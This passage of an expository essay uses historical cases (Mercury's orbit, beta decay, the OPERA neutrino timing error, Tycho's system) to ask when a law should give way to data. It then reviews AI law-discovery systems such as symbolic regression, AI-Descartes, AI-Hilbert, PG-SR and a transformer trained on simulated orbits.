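Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, so the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In Newton's theory, the pulls of the other planets account for about 532 of these. Venus contributes about 278, Jupiter 154, the Earth 90 and the rest about 10. The remaining 43 arcseconds a century would add up to one degree in about 8,400 years.

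The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859 as 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier suggested that a planet, or a group of small bodies, circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. He had good reason to think so, because in 1846 he had used the irregularities of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin had found Neptune within a degree of it. A country doctor now reported having seen a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier named the new planet Vulcan. But no one could reliably find it where the calculations put it, and photographs taken during eclipses between 1901 and 1908 showed nothing large enough to account for Mercury's motion.

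Others changed the law. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that if gravity weakened with the power 2.00000016 of the distance, not exactly 2, Mercury's orbit would turn by the observed amount. (Gillies counts only two challenges to Newton's law in two centuries, but Hall's is at least a third.) Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury, so it had to be tested on something else, such as the Moon. With Hall's exponent the Moon's orbit should turn by about an extra 138 arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out. Hugo von Seeliger kept Newton's law and in 1906 attributed the missing pull to dust near the Sun, in amounts he chose to match the observations.

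Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that, even without other planets, a planet's orbit turns during each revolution by an angle of

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the semi-major axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury's a is 57.9 million kilometres and its e is 0.206, so the angle is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Nothing in the formula can be adjusted to suit Mercury. Einstein's theory also implies that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and British expeditions reported values close to this from the eclipse of 1919.

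Mercury is a mixed case for Feyerabend. Le Verrier discovered the discrepancy by comparing Newton's theory with observations, without needing a rival theory. But for fifty-six years astronomers could reasonably regard it as a sign of unseen matter. It became strong evidence against Newton's law only when someone derived the right figure from a rival. The law gave way in its exact form but remains an extremely good approximation, since the extra turn in each revolution is less than a ten-millionth of a full circle.

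### The missing energy in beta decay

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of another element. Each decay of a given kind releases the same amount of energy, so if nothing else came out, the electron would have the same energy every time. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the electrons instead have a continuous range of energies. For bismuth-210, the range goes up to about 1.05 million electronvolts (MeV).

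In 1927, Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested whether all the electrons started with the full 1.05 MeV and some lost energy on the way out. They sealed a source inside a calorimeter, which measures heat, so that any energy the electrons lost would still register. They found about 0.35 MeV per decay, close to the average energy of the emerging electrons, which left an average of about 0.7 MeV per decay missing.

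In a 1930 lecture, Niels Bohr said that physicists had no theoretical or experimental argument for insisting that energy is conserved in beta decay. He thought it might be conserved only on average, over many processes. In December of that year, Wolfgang Pauli suggested in a letter that the nucleus also emits a light particle with no electric charge, which shares the energy with the electron and escapes from the calorimeter. Enrico Fermi later named it the neutrino.

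Both proposals fitted the electron energies, and choosing between them was like choosing between a wheel that creates energy and a wheel with a hidden battery. Pauli's particle was, if anything, harder to check than the battery, because nobody could open a box and look for it. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a neutrino could pass through about 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, roughly a thousand light years, and concluded that there was no practical way to observe one.

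But Pauli's proposal could be tested without detecting the neutrino. If the electron and neutrino share the energy the nucleus loses, the electron's maximum energy should equal that loss. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott tested this using radioactive chains that branch and rejoin. Bismuth-212, for example, can turn into lead-208 by emitting an electron and then an alpha particle, or an alpha particle and then an electron. In modern figures, counting the largest energy available in each beta decay, the first route releases 2.25 + 8.95 = 11.20 MeV and the second 6.21 + 5.00 = 11.21 MeV. The totals match apart from rounding, as they should if energy is conserved, whereas Bohr's proposal gave no reason to expect a match.

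Pauli's particle also saved the conservation of angular momentum, which would fail if the nucleus emitted only the electron. In 1934 Fermi used the particle to calculate how the electrons' energies should be distributed below the upper limit. Bohr withdrew his doubts in 1936. Twenty years later Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor at a rate of about three an hour.

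### Sixty nanoseconds

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, had reached its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy sooner than light would have. Light takes 2.44 milliseconds to travel the 731 kilometres, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds earlier. The estimated error was about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was a very unlikely explanation. The neutrinos would have travelled about 25 parts in a million faster than light, which contradicts special relativity. The physicists did not claim to have refuted relativity, and asked others to look for a mistake.

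There was already evidence against the result. In 1987 astronomers saw a star explode about 168,000 light years away, and detectors on Earth recorded its neutrinos about three hours before its light. We would expect this under relativity, because light takes some hours to get out of such an explosion. If those neutrinos had been 25 parts in a million faster than light, they would have arrived about four years early. A defender of the result could say that the star's neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's and that speed might depend on energy, but this was an extra assumption made to protect the claim.

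That November OPERA repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and found that the neutrinos arrived 62 nanoseconds early. The new pulses ruled out a mistake about when each neutrino had left CERN, but not a fault in the detector's own timing, which was the same as before. Early in 2012 the physicists found a badly connected optical cable that had delayed the signal to their clock by about 74 nanoseconds. A second fault, in the clock, had partly offset the delay. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, found no difference from the speed of light, and OPERA's corrected figure was 6.5 nanoseconds, well within the error.

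### Blaming the law, an assumption or the report

In each of these cases, physicists had to give something up, and logic did not determine what. For Mercury, they gave up the exact form of Newton's law of gravitation. For beta decay, they gave up the assumption that only an electron was emitted, and for Gran Sasso, the report of faster-than-light neutrinos.

One test is whether anybody has checked the law under similar conditions. It would have worked well in 2011, since particle accelerators rely on relativity every day. In 1930 it would have misled people because, as Bohr pointed out, nobody had established that energy is conserved in each single beta decay. Mercury moves through stronger gravity than any other planet, so the test gave some reason to doubt Newton's law there. But that reason would have been weak in 1859, because no one had a theory in which stronger gravity made the law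 less accurate.

It was more informative to ask whether the proposal that saved the law had other consequences, and whether observations confirmed them. Vulcan should have crossed the face of the Sun and appeared in eclipse photographs, but it did neither. The neutrino hypothesis passed the test with the branching chains two decades before anyone detected a neutrino. Because such checks take time, betting on Vulcan was reasonable in 1860, soon after Neptune's discovery, but unreasonable by 1908. In 1931 nobody could have decided between Bohr and Pauli on the evidence, so Bohr's position was not foolish.

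The failure of one rescue is not enough to refute a law, because another may succeed. John Couch Adams showed in 1853 that Laplace's explanation covered only about half of the change in the Moon's speed. Newton's law survived again, because much of the rest came from the Earth's slowing rotation, which made the length of the day an unreliable clock. The strongest evidence against Newton's law was that Einstein's theory gave Mercury's 43 arcseconds without adjustment and then passed a new test. Hall's exponent also fitted Mercury but failed for the Moon. Bohr's proposal made no numerical prediction, and the hypothesis of faster-than-light neutrinos made the wrong one for the exploding star.

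### The Sun circling the Earth

Yang and colleagues consider someone who sees the Sun rise and set every day. They judge that the Earth rotating is a good hypothesis for this person, and that the Sun circling the Earth is one that violates reality. In 1600, a well-informed astronomer had strong reasons to reach the opposite judgment.

If the Earth turns, the ground at Pisa moves east at about 336 metres a second. A stone dropped from a 50-metre tower takes 3.2 seconds to fall, so according to the physics taught in universities in 1600, which did not include inertia, it should land more than a kilometre to the west. But it lands at the foot of the tower. If the Earth also circles the Sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year. Tycho Brahe could measure positions to about one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) and found no shift, so the stars would have to be at least 700 times as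 far away as Saturn. Stars of middling brightness also looked about an arcminute wide to Tycho, and at that distance they would have to be as big as the Earth's whole orbit. We now know that the eye and the air produce this apparent width, but the objection was reasonable at the time.

Tycho proposed that the Sun and Moon circle a resting Earth while the other planets circle the Sun. This fits the positions of the planets as well as Copernicus's system does. To see why, let E and P be the positions of the Earth and a planet measured from the Sun. In Copernicus's system, an observer on Earth sees the planet in the direction P − E. In Tycho's, the Sun is at −E from the Earth and the planet is at P from the Sun, so the planet is again at P − E from the Earth. Tycho's system also fixes the relative sizes of the orbits, which had been an advantage of Copernicus's system over Ptolemy's. In 1610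 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's, which refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's.

An astronomer in 1600 who wanted a hypothesis that fitted the observations and agreed with accepted physics would therefore have chosen Tycho's. Feyerabend notes that Ptolemy had called the Earth's motion "entirely ridiculous", and Copernicus revived the idea against the accepted theory. The hypotheses that kept the Earth at rest lost most of their support when the physics changed. With inertia, a stone dropped from a tower on a moving Earth keeps the eastward motion it had at the top. In Newton's theory two bodies circle their common centre of mass, and since the Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as the Earth, that point lies only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre.

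Direct evidence that the Earth moves came later. In 1729 James Bradley reported that the stars shift by up to 20 arcseconds during the year because the Earth moves across their light, much as rain seems to slant towards someone walking. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift Tycho had looked for, in a nearby star, and found it was about a hundredth of what Tycho could have detected. Léon Foucault's pendulum of 1851, whose swing turned by about 11 degrees an hour in Paris, showed the Earth's daily rotation. So Yang and colleagues are right that a Sun circling the Earth contradicts what we know. But in 1600 the hypothesis they recommend, that the Earth rotates, was the one that contradicted accepted physics.

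## Programs that search for rules and equations

Newton and Einstein each worked with a handful of hypotheses at a time, but a program can try ten thousand formulas on one table of data. Most that fit will be wrong, so the people who write such programs have to decide what to require besides fit. Many now require agreement with accepted laws, so they have to specify in code what happens when a hypothesis breaks one.

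### Rules from examples

Inductive logic programming is a branch of computer science whose programs build general rules, in the notation of formal logic, from particular examples and background knowledge. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, introduce it with a family. The background knowledge, B, contains these statements:

- X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y.
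- Henry is Jane's father.
- Jane is the mother of John and of Alice.

B does not define "parent". The positive examples, E⁺, are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. The negative examples, E⁻, are that John is not Henry's grandfather and Alice is not John's. The program has to propose a rule, H, that accounts for the examples. A sensible one is "X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y".

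Muggleton and De Raedt set four conditions. Below, ∧ means "and", ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ⊥ stands for a contradiction.

| Condition | Symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior satisfiability | B ∧ E⁻ ⊭ ⊥ | The background does not contradict the negative examples |
| Posterior satisfiability | B ∧ H ∧ E⁻ ⊭ ⊥ | The background, the new rule and the negative examples are consistent together |
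| Prior necessity | B ⊭ E⁺ | The background alone does not entail the positive examples |
| Posterior sufficiency | B ∧ H ⊨ E⁺ | The background and the new rule entail the positive examples |

The rule about mothers meets all four conditions. Prior necessity and posterior sufficiency restate parts of the hypothetico-deductive definition, with B in place of k. Posterior satisfiability plays the same role as that definition's consistency clause, but also takes into account statements known to be false.

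If the program proposes "everyone is everyone's grandfather", both positive examples follow, so the rule fits them. But the rule also entails that John is Henry's grandfather, which contradicts E⁻, so posterior satisfiability excludes it.

The slightly subtler bad rule "everyone is a parent of everyone" meets all four conditions, although it implies that Jane is her own parent and that Henry is his own grandfather. It makes Jane a parent of John and Alice, so it entails both positive examples. It does not make John or Alice anyone's grandfather, because B lists no children for either of them, so it is consistent with both negative examples. Those negative examples concern particular people, but Muggleton and De Raedt also allow general statements as evidence, such as "no one is their own grandfather." Adding that statement produces a contradiction, so the rule fails.

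Such prohibitions matter because most systems of this kind allow only rules with positive conclusions in B and H. These rules can never contradict one another, since they would all be true in a world where every relation held between all things. A law in B therefore does not by itself exclude a conflicting hypothesis. If B contains "all planets orbit from west to east" and the program proposes "all planets orbit from east to west", the two are consistent until the user adds that nothing orbits in both directions.

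Muggleton and De Raedt report that in most applications, users supply only positive examples and treat as false any fact that does not follow from the background knowledge B and the examples. This closed-world assumption excludes reasonable rules along with implausible ones. Suppose B lists Tweety and Oliver as birds, and the only example is that Tweety flies. The rule "All birds fly" entails that Oliver flies. That does not follow from B and the example, so it is treated as false and the rule is rejected.

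Even with many prohibitions, many hypotheses can satisfy the four conditions. Suppose an expedition reports a creature with wings and a beak. If B contains the information that birds have wings and beaks and that vultures are carnivorous birds, then "it is a bird" entails the report, and so does "it is a vulture". Muggleton and De Raedt ask how we know from B and the report that the vulture hypothesis is more speculative, and they answer using probability. In this case, B implies that every vulture is a bird, so "vulture" cannot be more probable than "bird". This reasoning cannot rank two hypotheses when neither entails the other, such as Kepler's formula and the quadratic.

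### Formulas from tables of numbers

Symbolic regression is the automatic search for a formula that fits a table of data. In ordinary curve fitting, someone chooses a form, such as T = p + qa + ra², and a program adjusts the constants p, q and r. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The user supplies building blocks such as +, −, ×, ÷ and √. The program combines them into candidate formulas, adjusts the constants in each, measures how far each formula's results are from the data, and makes new candidates out of the better ones. Genetic programming, the traditional method, makes new candidates by altering a piece of a formula at random or swapping pieces between two formulas, over many generations.

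If a program can use √, Kepler's law is the very short formula a × √a, and the program should find it early. No formula for T built only from +, −, × and ÷ can express the law, so a search limited to those operations will end with something like the quadratic.

Fit alone is a poor guide here, as it was for the three planets. The survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that when data are few or noisy, a search can find many formulas with similar error, most of them incompatible with what scientists already know about the subject. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, explain that a program can always improve the fit by making the formula more complicated. The usual remedy is to keep the best-fitting formula at each level of complexity and choose the one after which more complexity adds little accuracy. This requires judgments about how to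 measure error, how to measure complexity and where the gains stop.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo would replace these judgments with a posterior probability for each formula. Their prior depends on how often each operation, such as multiplication or a logarithm, occurs in a collection of published formulas. This is close to Goodman's rule, which favors hypotheses whose terms have often been used in past predictions. In one test, they generated points from the line y = −2.3 + 4.1x, added random errors, and gave the points to their program and to PySR, a widely used traditional program. Both found the line when the errors were small. When the errors were large, PySR returned formulas that fitted the errors, while their program returned either the line or a simpler formula.

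They add that the prior stops mattering as data accumulate, unless it gives a formula a probability of zero. This is true when the formulas give different values at the measured distances, but the prior still matters when they differ only by a term that is zero at every one of those distances.

Small samples are a further difficulty. To save computing time, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use an approximation in which the reward for fit depends on the logarithm of the squared error. The quadratic passes exactly through the tabulated figures for Venus, the Earth and Mars, so its squared error is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Kepler's law misses the rounded figures by up to 0.0004 years. Taken literally, the approximation would prefer the quadratic by an infinite margin. This doesn't refute the method, because the approximation is meant for larger samples, but people most need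 help with small ones.

The common test of such a program is to hide some of the data at random and see how well its formula predicts them. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, call this a misleading stand-in for discovery, because the hidden points lie in the same range as the others. Their example is a cooling object. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes is very accurate for that period, but then predicts that the object will become colder than the room. PySR's formula from the same data extrapolates much better.

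Testing outside the range can still fail to distinguish two formulas. For example, x² and x² + log x differ by about 0.05 per cent at x = 100, the size of Newton's correction to Jupiter's period, and a little noise hides that difference. ERBench, a set of test problems, therefore checks whether a program recovers the formula that generated the data, and keeps some of its formulas secret so that nobody can tune a program to them. This test is stricter, and perhaps too strict as a measure of scientific success. If the data came from Newton's theory with the planets' masses included, a program that returned Kepler's law would fail.

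### Asking a theorem prover

AI-Descartes, a system that Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023) describe in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, checks formulas against both data and a theory. A symbolic regression program produces several formulas that fit the data. An automated theorem prover, a program that looks for formal proofs, then tries to establish whether each formula follows from a list of axioms or contradicts them. When a formula does not follow, the system calculates how far its values are from those the theory implies.

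One of the test problems was Kepler's third law in Newton's version,

p = √(4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂))),

where p is the period, d the distance between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ their masses and G the gravitational constant. The axioms define the centre of mass, the distance, the gravitational and centrifugal forces and the period, set the two forces equal, and require the quantities to be positive. The data came from the solar system, from planets of other stars, and from pairs of stars that orbit each other. The table gives some of the results, in scaled units. Each error combines the relative errors for all the bodies in the dataset, and the last column lists the quantities whose effect on the period the formula represents correctly.

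| Data | Formula for p | Error against data | Error against theory | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.0129 | 0.0146 | distance |
| Solar system | √(0.1316(d³ + d)) | 1.9348 | 1.9385 | nothing |
| Double stars | 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.0023 | 0.0059 | nothing |
| Double stars | (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d)/√(m₁ + m₂) | 0.0032 | 0.0038 | nothing |
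| Double stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.0058 | 0.0014 | distance and both masses |

For the double stars, the long formula fits the observations best and the nearly Newtonian one fits worst, but ranking the formulas by closeness to the theory exactly reverses the order. There were only four pairs of stars, so an elaborate formula could match them easily.

In the solar-system rows, how well a formula fits depends on how the error is measured. The program minimized the absolute error, so Neptune, with a period of about 60,000 days, counted for far more than Mercury, with a period of 88 days. The extra d in the second formula makes almost no difference for Neptune, but it gives Mercury a period of about 242 days.

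Cornelio and colleagues test which quantities a formula handles correctly by widening the range of one quantity at a time by a factor of ten and checking whether the formula drifts away from the theory. The same test would show that the quadratic, which is very close to Kepler's law between Venus and Mars, fails outside that range. At ten times the distance of Mars, the quadratic gives a period of 96 years, while Kepler's law gives 59.5. At a tenth of the distance of Venus, the quadratic gives a negative period.

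The theorem prover could not derive any of the formulas in the Kepler test, not even the good one for double stars, which has 0.9967 where the theory requires 1. A system that accepted only what followed from the axioms, or rejected whatever contradicted them, would have been left with no formula. Measuring a formula's distance from the theory amounts to applying a law with a range and a margin. This seems the right choice for noisy data, though someone still has to decide how much distance is too much.

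The prover did succeed on a problem from chemistry, predicting the amount of gas that sticks to a surface at a given pressure. It proved that a formula with two constants and an error of 0.180 followed from the accepted theory of the process. A rival formula had an error of only 0.063, but its numerator, P² + 2P − 1, where P is the pressure, is negative at low pressures. The rival therefore implies that a negative amount of gas sticks to the surface, much as the quadratic implied negative periods.

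For a third problem, Cornelio and colleagues used atomic-clock measurements of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. The search found a constant times v², where v is the clock's speed, rather than Einstein's formula. This is almost exactly what Einstein's formula reduces to at low speeds, and the prover confirmed that it stays within 2 per cent of Einstein's formula up to 100,000 kilometres a second, a third of the speed of light. At the speed of light, the fitted formula would have a clock run at about half its normal rate, while Einstein's has it stop. Cornelio and colleagues then replaced the axiom that light always travels at the same speed with an older assumption, that light from a moving object picks up some of the object's speed. Under the altered axioms moving clocks do not slow down, and the prover found none of the fitted formulas compatible with them. Data can count against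 a theory in this way, but only because a person supplied both theories.

### Dropping an axiom

*Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) describes AI-Hilbert, a later system from an overlapping group that can discard an axiom on its own. AI-Hilbert searches for an equation that is close to both the data and the axioms at the same time, whereas AI-Descartes finds formulas first and checks them afterwards. The method applies to polynomial equations, which can express more than polynomial functions. For example, T = a^1.5 is not a polynomial in a, but squaring both sides gives T² = a³, which is a polynomial equation in T and a.

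The proofs work by multiplication and addition. Write each axiom as an expression that equals zero. Any such expression times another polynomial is still zero, and so is a sum of these products. Take circular orbits in units of years and the Earth's distance, with w for the number of revolutions a year. Newton's law of gravitation and laws of motion give a³w² − 1 = 0, and the definition of w gives wT − 1 = 0. Multiply the first expression by T², multiply the second by a³(wT + 1), and subtract:

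T²(a³w² − 1) − a³(wT + 1)(wT − 1) = a³ − T².

The left side is zero, so T² = a³. The multipliers T² and a³(wT + 1) give a proof that a reader can check with school algebra. AI-Hilbert looks for the equation and the multipliers together. If no exact proof exists, it reports the part of the equation that the axioms do not account for.

Contradictory axioms would make this method useless, because a contradiction entails every statement, so every equation would be at distance zero from the theory. Cory-Wright and colleagues therefore limit the number of axioms that a proof may use, and the program picks the subset that gives the best agreement with the data.

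They tried this on Kepler's law. They gave the program five correct axioms, much like those for AI-Descartes, and one false formula, p²m₁ = 0.1319(d₁ + d₂)³, which AI-Descartes had found for planets of other stars. Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two bodies from their centre of mass. The program could use at most five of the six axioms, and its data came from the four pairs of stars. It returned Newton's version of the law, with a proof that did not use the false formula.

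The discarded formula is false as an exact law, but it is a good approximation for a planet because it leaves out only the smaller mass. For two equal stars, it makes the period too long by a factor of √2, or 41 per cent. The program did on a small scale what physicists did with Kepler's exact law, and it could do so because it had data from outside the range where the old formula worked.

The same method chose between the two assumptions about light in about six seconds, favouring the constant speed. But Cory-Wright and colleagues had specified that one of those two axioms had to be dropped, which made the task much easier than finding a false axiom in a long list.

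They also removed correct axioms to see how many observations would make up for them, this time using error-free artificial data. With only the definition of the centre of mass missing, the program recovered the law from 46 observations. With every axiom missing, it needed 71. Below these thresholds it returned wrong equations, even though their total error on the data was under 0.00001.

The approach has practical limits. Cory-Wright and colleagues could not solve problems that combined more than 15 variables with very long proofs, and much of physics needs derivatives and integrals that are hard to convert into polynomials. The user also chooses how heavily the program penalizes departures from the theory relative to departures from the data. If the weight on the theory is very large, the program will rarely depart from an axiom to fit the data.

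### The pseudo-equation trap

Most sciences have nothing like a complete set of axioms. A biologist knows that bacteria do not grow in boiling water, but cannot derive a growth formula from first principles. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents PG-SR, a system that uses scattered knowledge of this kind. The paper uses the term "pseudo-equation trap" for the tendency of symbolic regression to return equations that fit the observations but conflict with scientific principles.

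PG-SR first uses a language model to list what scientists know about the problem. Human experts compare the list with the data and strike out what they doubt, and the model turns the rest into a short program, the constraint checker. Another language model then proposes candidate formulas. For the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*, the checker fails a formula that predicts growth where there are no bacteria, growth at lethal temperatures or acidities, or more than one peak in growth as temperature or acidity varies.

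A formula that breaks a constraint early in the search can still be a useful step towards a good one, so PG-SR increases the penalty for violations gradually. A formula that passes the checker scores between 0.4 and 1.6, depending on its fit. One that fails starts on the same scale, but its score falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, the best-fitting formula that fails can still score about 1.28 at the halfway point. After about 80 per cent of the search, every formula that fails ranks below every formula that passes.

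Xiao and colleagues measured errors on data inside the training range and on data outside it, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. For *E. coli*, PySR had an error of 0.151 inside and 0.710 outside, and another genetic program, GP-GOMEA, went from 0.368 to 45.1. PG-SR had 0.00132 inside and 0.00159 outside. These are each program's best results over several runs. When Xiao and colleagues added the checker and the gradual tightening to PySR and to a program based on a language model, both extrapolated better than before, so the constraints help other programs too. They also removed parts of PG-SR one at a time:

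| Version of PG-SR | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00132 | 0.00159 |
| Without the initial set of formulas drawn from the data | 0.00570 | 0.0509 |
| With violators discarded at once | 0.00128 | 0.298 |
| Without the later refinement of formulas | 0.0875 | 0.191 |

The third row is a problem for the theory behind the system. Xiao and colleagues formally define a pseudo-equation as one whose error on the training data is close to zero and whose expected error on new data is large, and they treat a large expected error as the same thing as "violating scientific principles". But when the program immediately discarded formulas that violated the stated principles, so that every formula it kept had passed the checker, the result still had a large error outside the range. It fitted slightly better than the complete system's result inside the range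 and was nearly 190 times worse outside it.

A formula can also violate a known law and still predict new data accurately. A constant times v² violates special relativity but is accurate to 2 per cent up to a third of the speed of light. The quadratic violates Kepler's law but would do very well on any new planet between Venus and Mars. The definition also doesn't match the experiments. Its expected error is an average over new data of the same kind as the training data, so the mathematics does not apply to the tests outside that range, which Xiao and colleagues rightly care about most.

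They also prove a theorem, which they describe as a guarantee against pseudo-equations. The constraints reduce the set of permitted formulas, which leaves less freedom to fit noise and so lowers the upper bound on how much the expected error can exceed the training error. The theorem assumes that the true formula is in the smaller set, but the proof of the inequality never uses that assumption, so the inequality would hold for any smaller set. If the only permitted formula were "every planet's period is five years", its error on new planets would be much like its error on the old ones, and both would be large. The guarantee is useful because of the assumption that the set contains the true formula, and that assumption has to come from the experts.

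One of the test problems shows how easily the guarantee can fail. The data describe an oscillator with position x and velocity v, and one constraint is that friction opposes the motion. In the equation that generated the data, the velocity terms are −0.5v³ and −0.5xv. At x = −0.5 and v = 0.5 they equal −0.0625 and +0.125, a net push in the direction of motion, so the true formula breaks the constraint if it is read strictly. A checker that tested only whether the swings die down overall would accept the formula. Whether the guarantee applies therefore depends on how the code tests the constraint as well as on what the constraint states.

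### When the accepted law is wrong

Xiao and colleagues also gave PG-SR false constraints for *E. coli*, which put the best growth at 15 °C and pH 4 instead of 37 °C and pH 7. The results were worse than with correct constraints and about as good as with none. They credit the gradual tightening of the constraints, which lets the data keep some influence. But the list of constraints stays fixed throughout the search, so a user who did not already suspect the 15 °C figure would not learn from the run where the error was.

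Suppose an inductive logic programming system's background knowledge contains the exact form of Kepler's third law and Jupiter's distance. Together these give Jupiter a period of 4,335 days, but a new measurement gives 4,333. The measurement supplies a negative example, "Jupiter's period is not 4,335 days". The background knowledge contradicts this example, so prior satisfiability fails before anyone proposes a rule, and adding a rule cannot remove the contradiction. The user learns that either the background knowledge or the measurement is wrong, but not which.

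AI-Descartes would report that Newton's correction lies 0.05 per cent from the theory and that the exact law lies at zero. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the system assumes the background theory is correct and complete. A user who doubted the law could run the prover again with other axioms, as Cornelio and colleagues did with the speed of light. In the Bayesian approach of Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, the correction would eventually become more probable than the exact law, as long as its prior was not zero. AI-Hilbert could drop the exact law and keep Newton's axioms, provided that somebody had included them in the list.

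That proviso is serious because scientists have often needed a statement that nobody had yet written down. When energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, Pauli kept the conservation of energy and proposed a new particle. Cornelio and colleagues discuss abductive reasoning, a search for missing axioms that would explain a formula, but they had not yet built it into AI-Descartes.

If a list of axioms for beta decay included both "energy is conserved in every decay" and "only an electron comes out", the two together would contradict the measured energies, and a program like AI-Hilbert would have to drop one. Dropping either one would fit the measurements, so the program would choose by the number of axioms it could keep, the complexity of the resulting equation and the weight the user had set. Physicists made more progress by turning to the branching radioactive chains, which were not in the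 original table.

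## A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravitation

A program that searches for formulas returns something a person or a theorem prover can compare with a law, but a neural network trained to predict returns only predictions. It stores what it has learned in millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody can read a law off them. Even an almost perfect fit to the observations therefore leaves open whether anything inside the network agrees with the law that produced them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this agreement in a network trained to predict planetary orbits.

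### Ten million solar systems

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets at distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun). The simulation used Newton's laws but left out the planets' pulls on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. The network received only positions, recorded weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the other half.

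The network was a transformer, the type used in most language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion items. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins, so the network predicted a bin rather than an exact number.

The network predicted the paths of planets in unseen systems very well, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. One step ahead, its mean squared error was 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet had not moved, though that guess is a weak baseline over a single week. A hundred steps ahead, the network's error was 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, still about a thousand times smaller than that of the same guess.

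### Asking for the force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of examples of a new task, which was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the force at 1 per cent of the recorded positions and had the network predict the rest. The predicted forces were inaccurate in both direction and strength.

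Next they fine-tuned it to output only the strength of the force, using about 10,000 simulated systems with one star and one planet. They drew 1,000 of its predictions at random and gave them to the symbolic regression program PySR, together with the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They repeated this with four more random draws. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Force proportional to |
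|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 do not contain the distance. Their values stay between 0.54 and 1 whatever the masses are, so the force could never vary by as much as a factor of two. In reality, the Sun pulls about 6,000 times harder at Mercury's distance than at Neptune's. The formula for sample 4 changes sign every 3.14 AU, although the strength of a force cannot be negative.

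To check that the procedure could work, Vafa and colleagues ran it on a simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted forces by averaging those in the two most similar labelled cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the learner's predictions.

They conclude that the network applies a different law to each slice of the data. That seems a little too strong. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples, which the paper calls galaxies, came from one test set. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found that PySR tends to fit the errors when they are large, so five unrelated formulas may mean only that the network's forces follow no simple rule in m₁, m₂ and r. Under either interpretation, the forces do not follow Newton's law.

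### The inductive bias probe

A single failed task might be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test. It starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. The theorem states that if every function is equally likely to have generated the data, no learning method does better than any other on average. For example, if a planet's period could depend on its distance in any way, with every way equally likely, then 11.87 years and 13.7 years would be equally good guesses for Jupiter's period, even given the periods of Venus, the Earth and Mars. A method that extrapolates well must therefore favour some functions over others, and this preference is called its inductive bias.

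In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion depends entirely on its state, which consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star. The probe checks whether the network favours functions of this state, as it should if it has learned Newtonian mechanics.

1. Choose a random quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of its components, and calculate it for one moment in each of 100 solar systems.
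2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, then have it predict the quantity for other systems.
3. Repeat this for 100 such quantities, each time starting from the original network.
4. Take two moments, possibly from different systems, and see how close the predictions for them are across all 100 copies. If they are always close, the network treats the two moments as alike.
5. Do the same with an ideal learner, the oracle, that receives the true state. Then check whether the network and the oracle treat the same pairs as alike.

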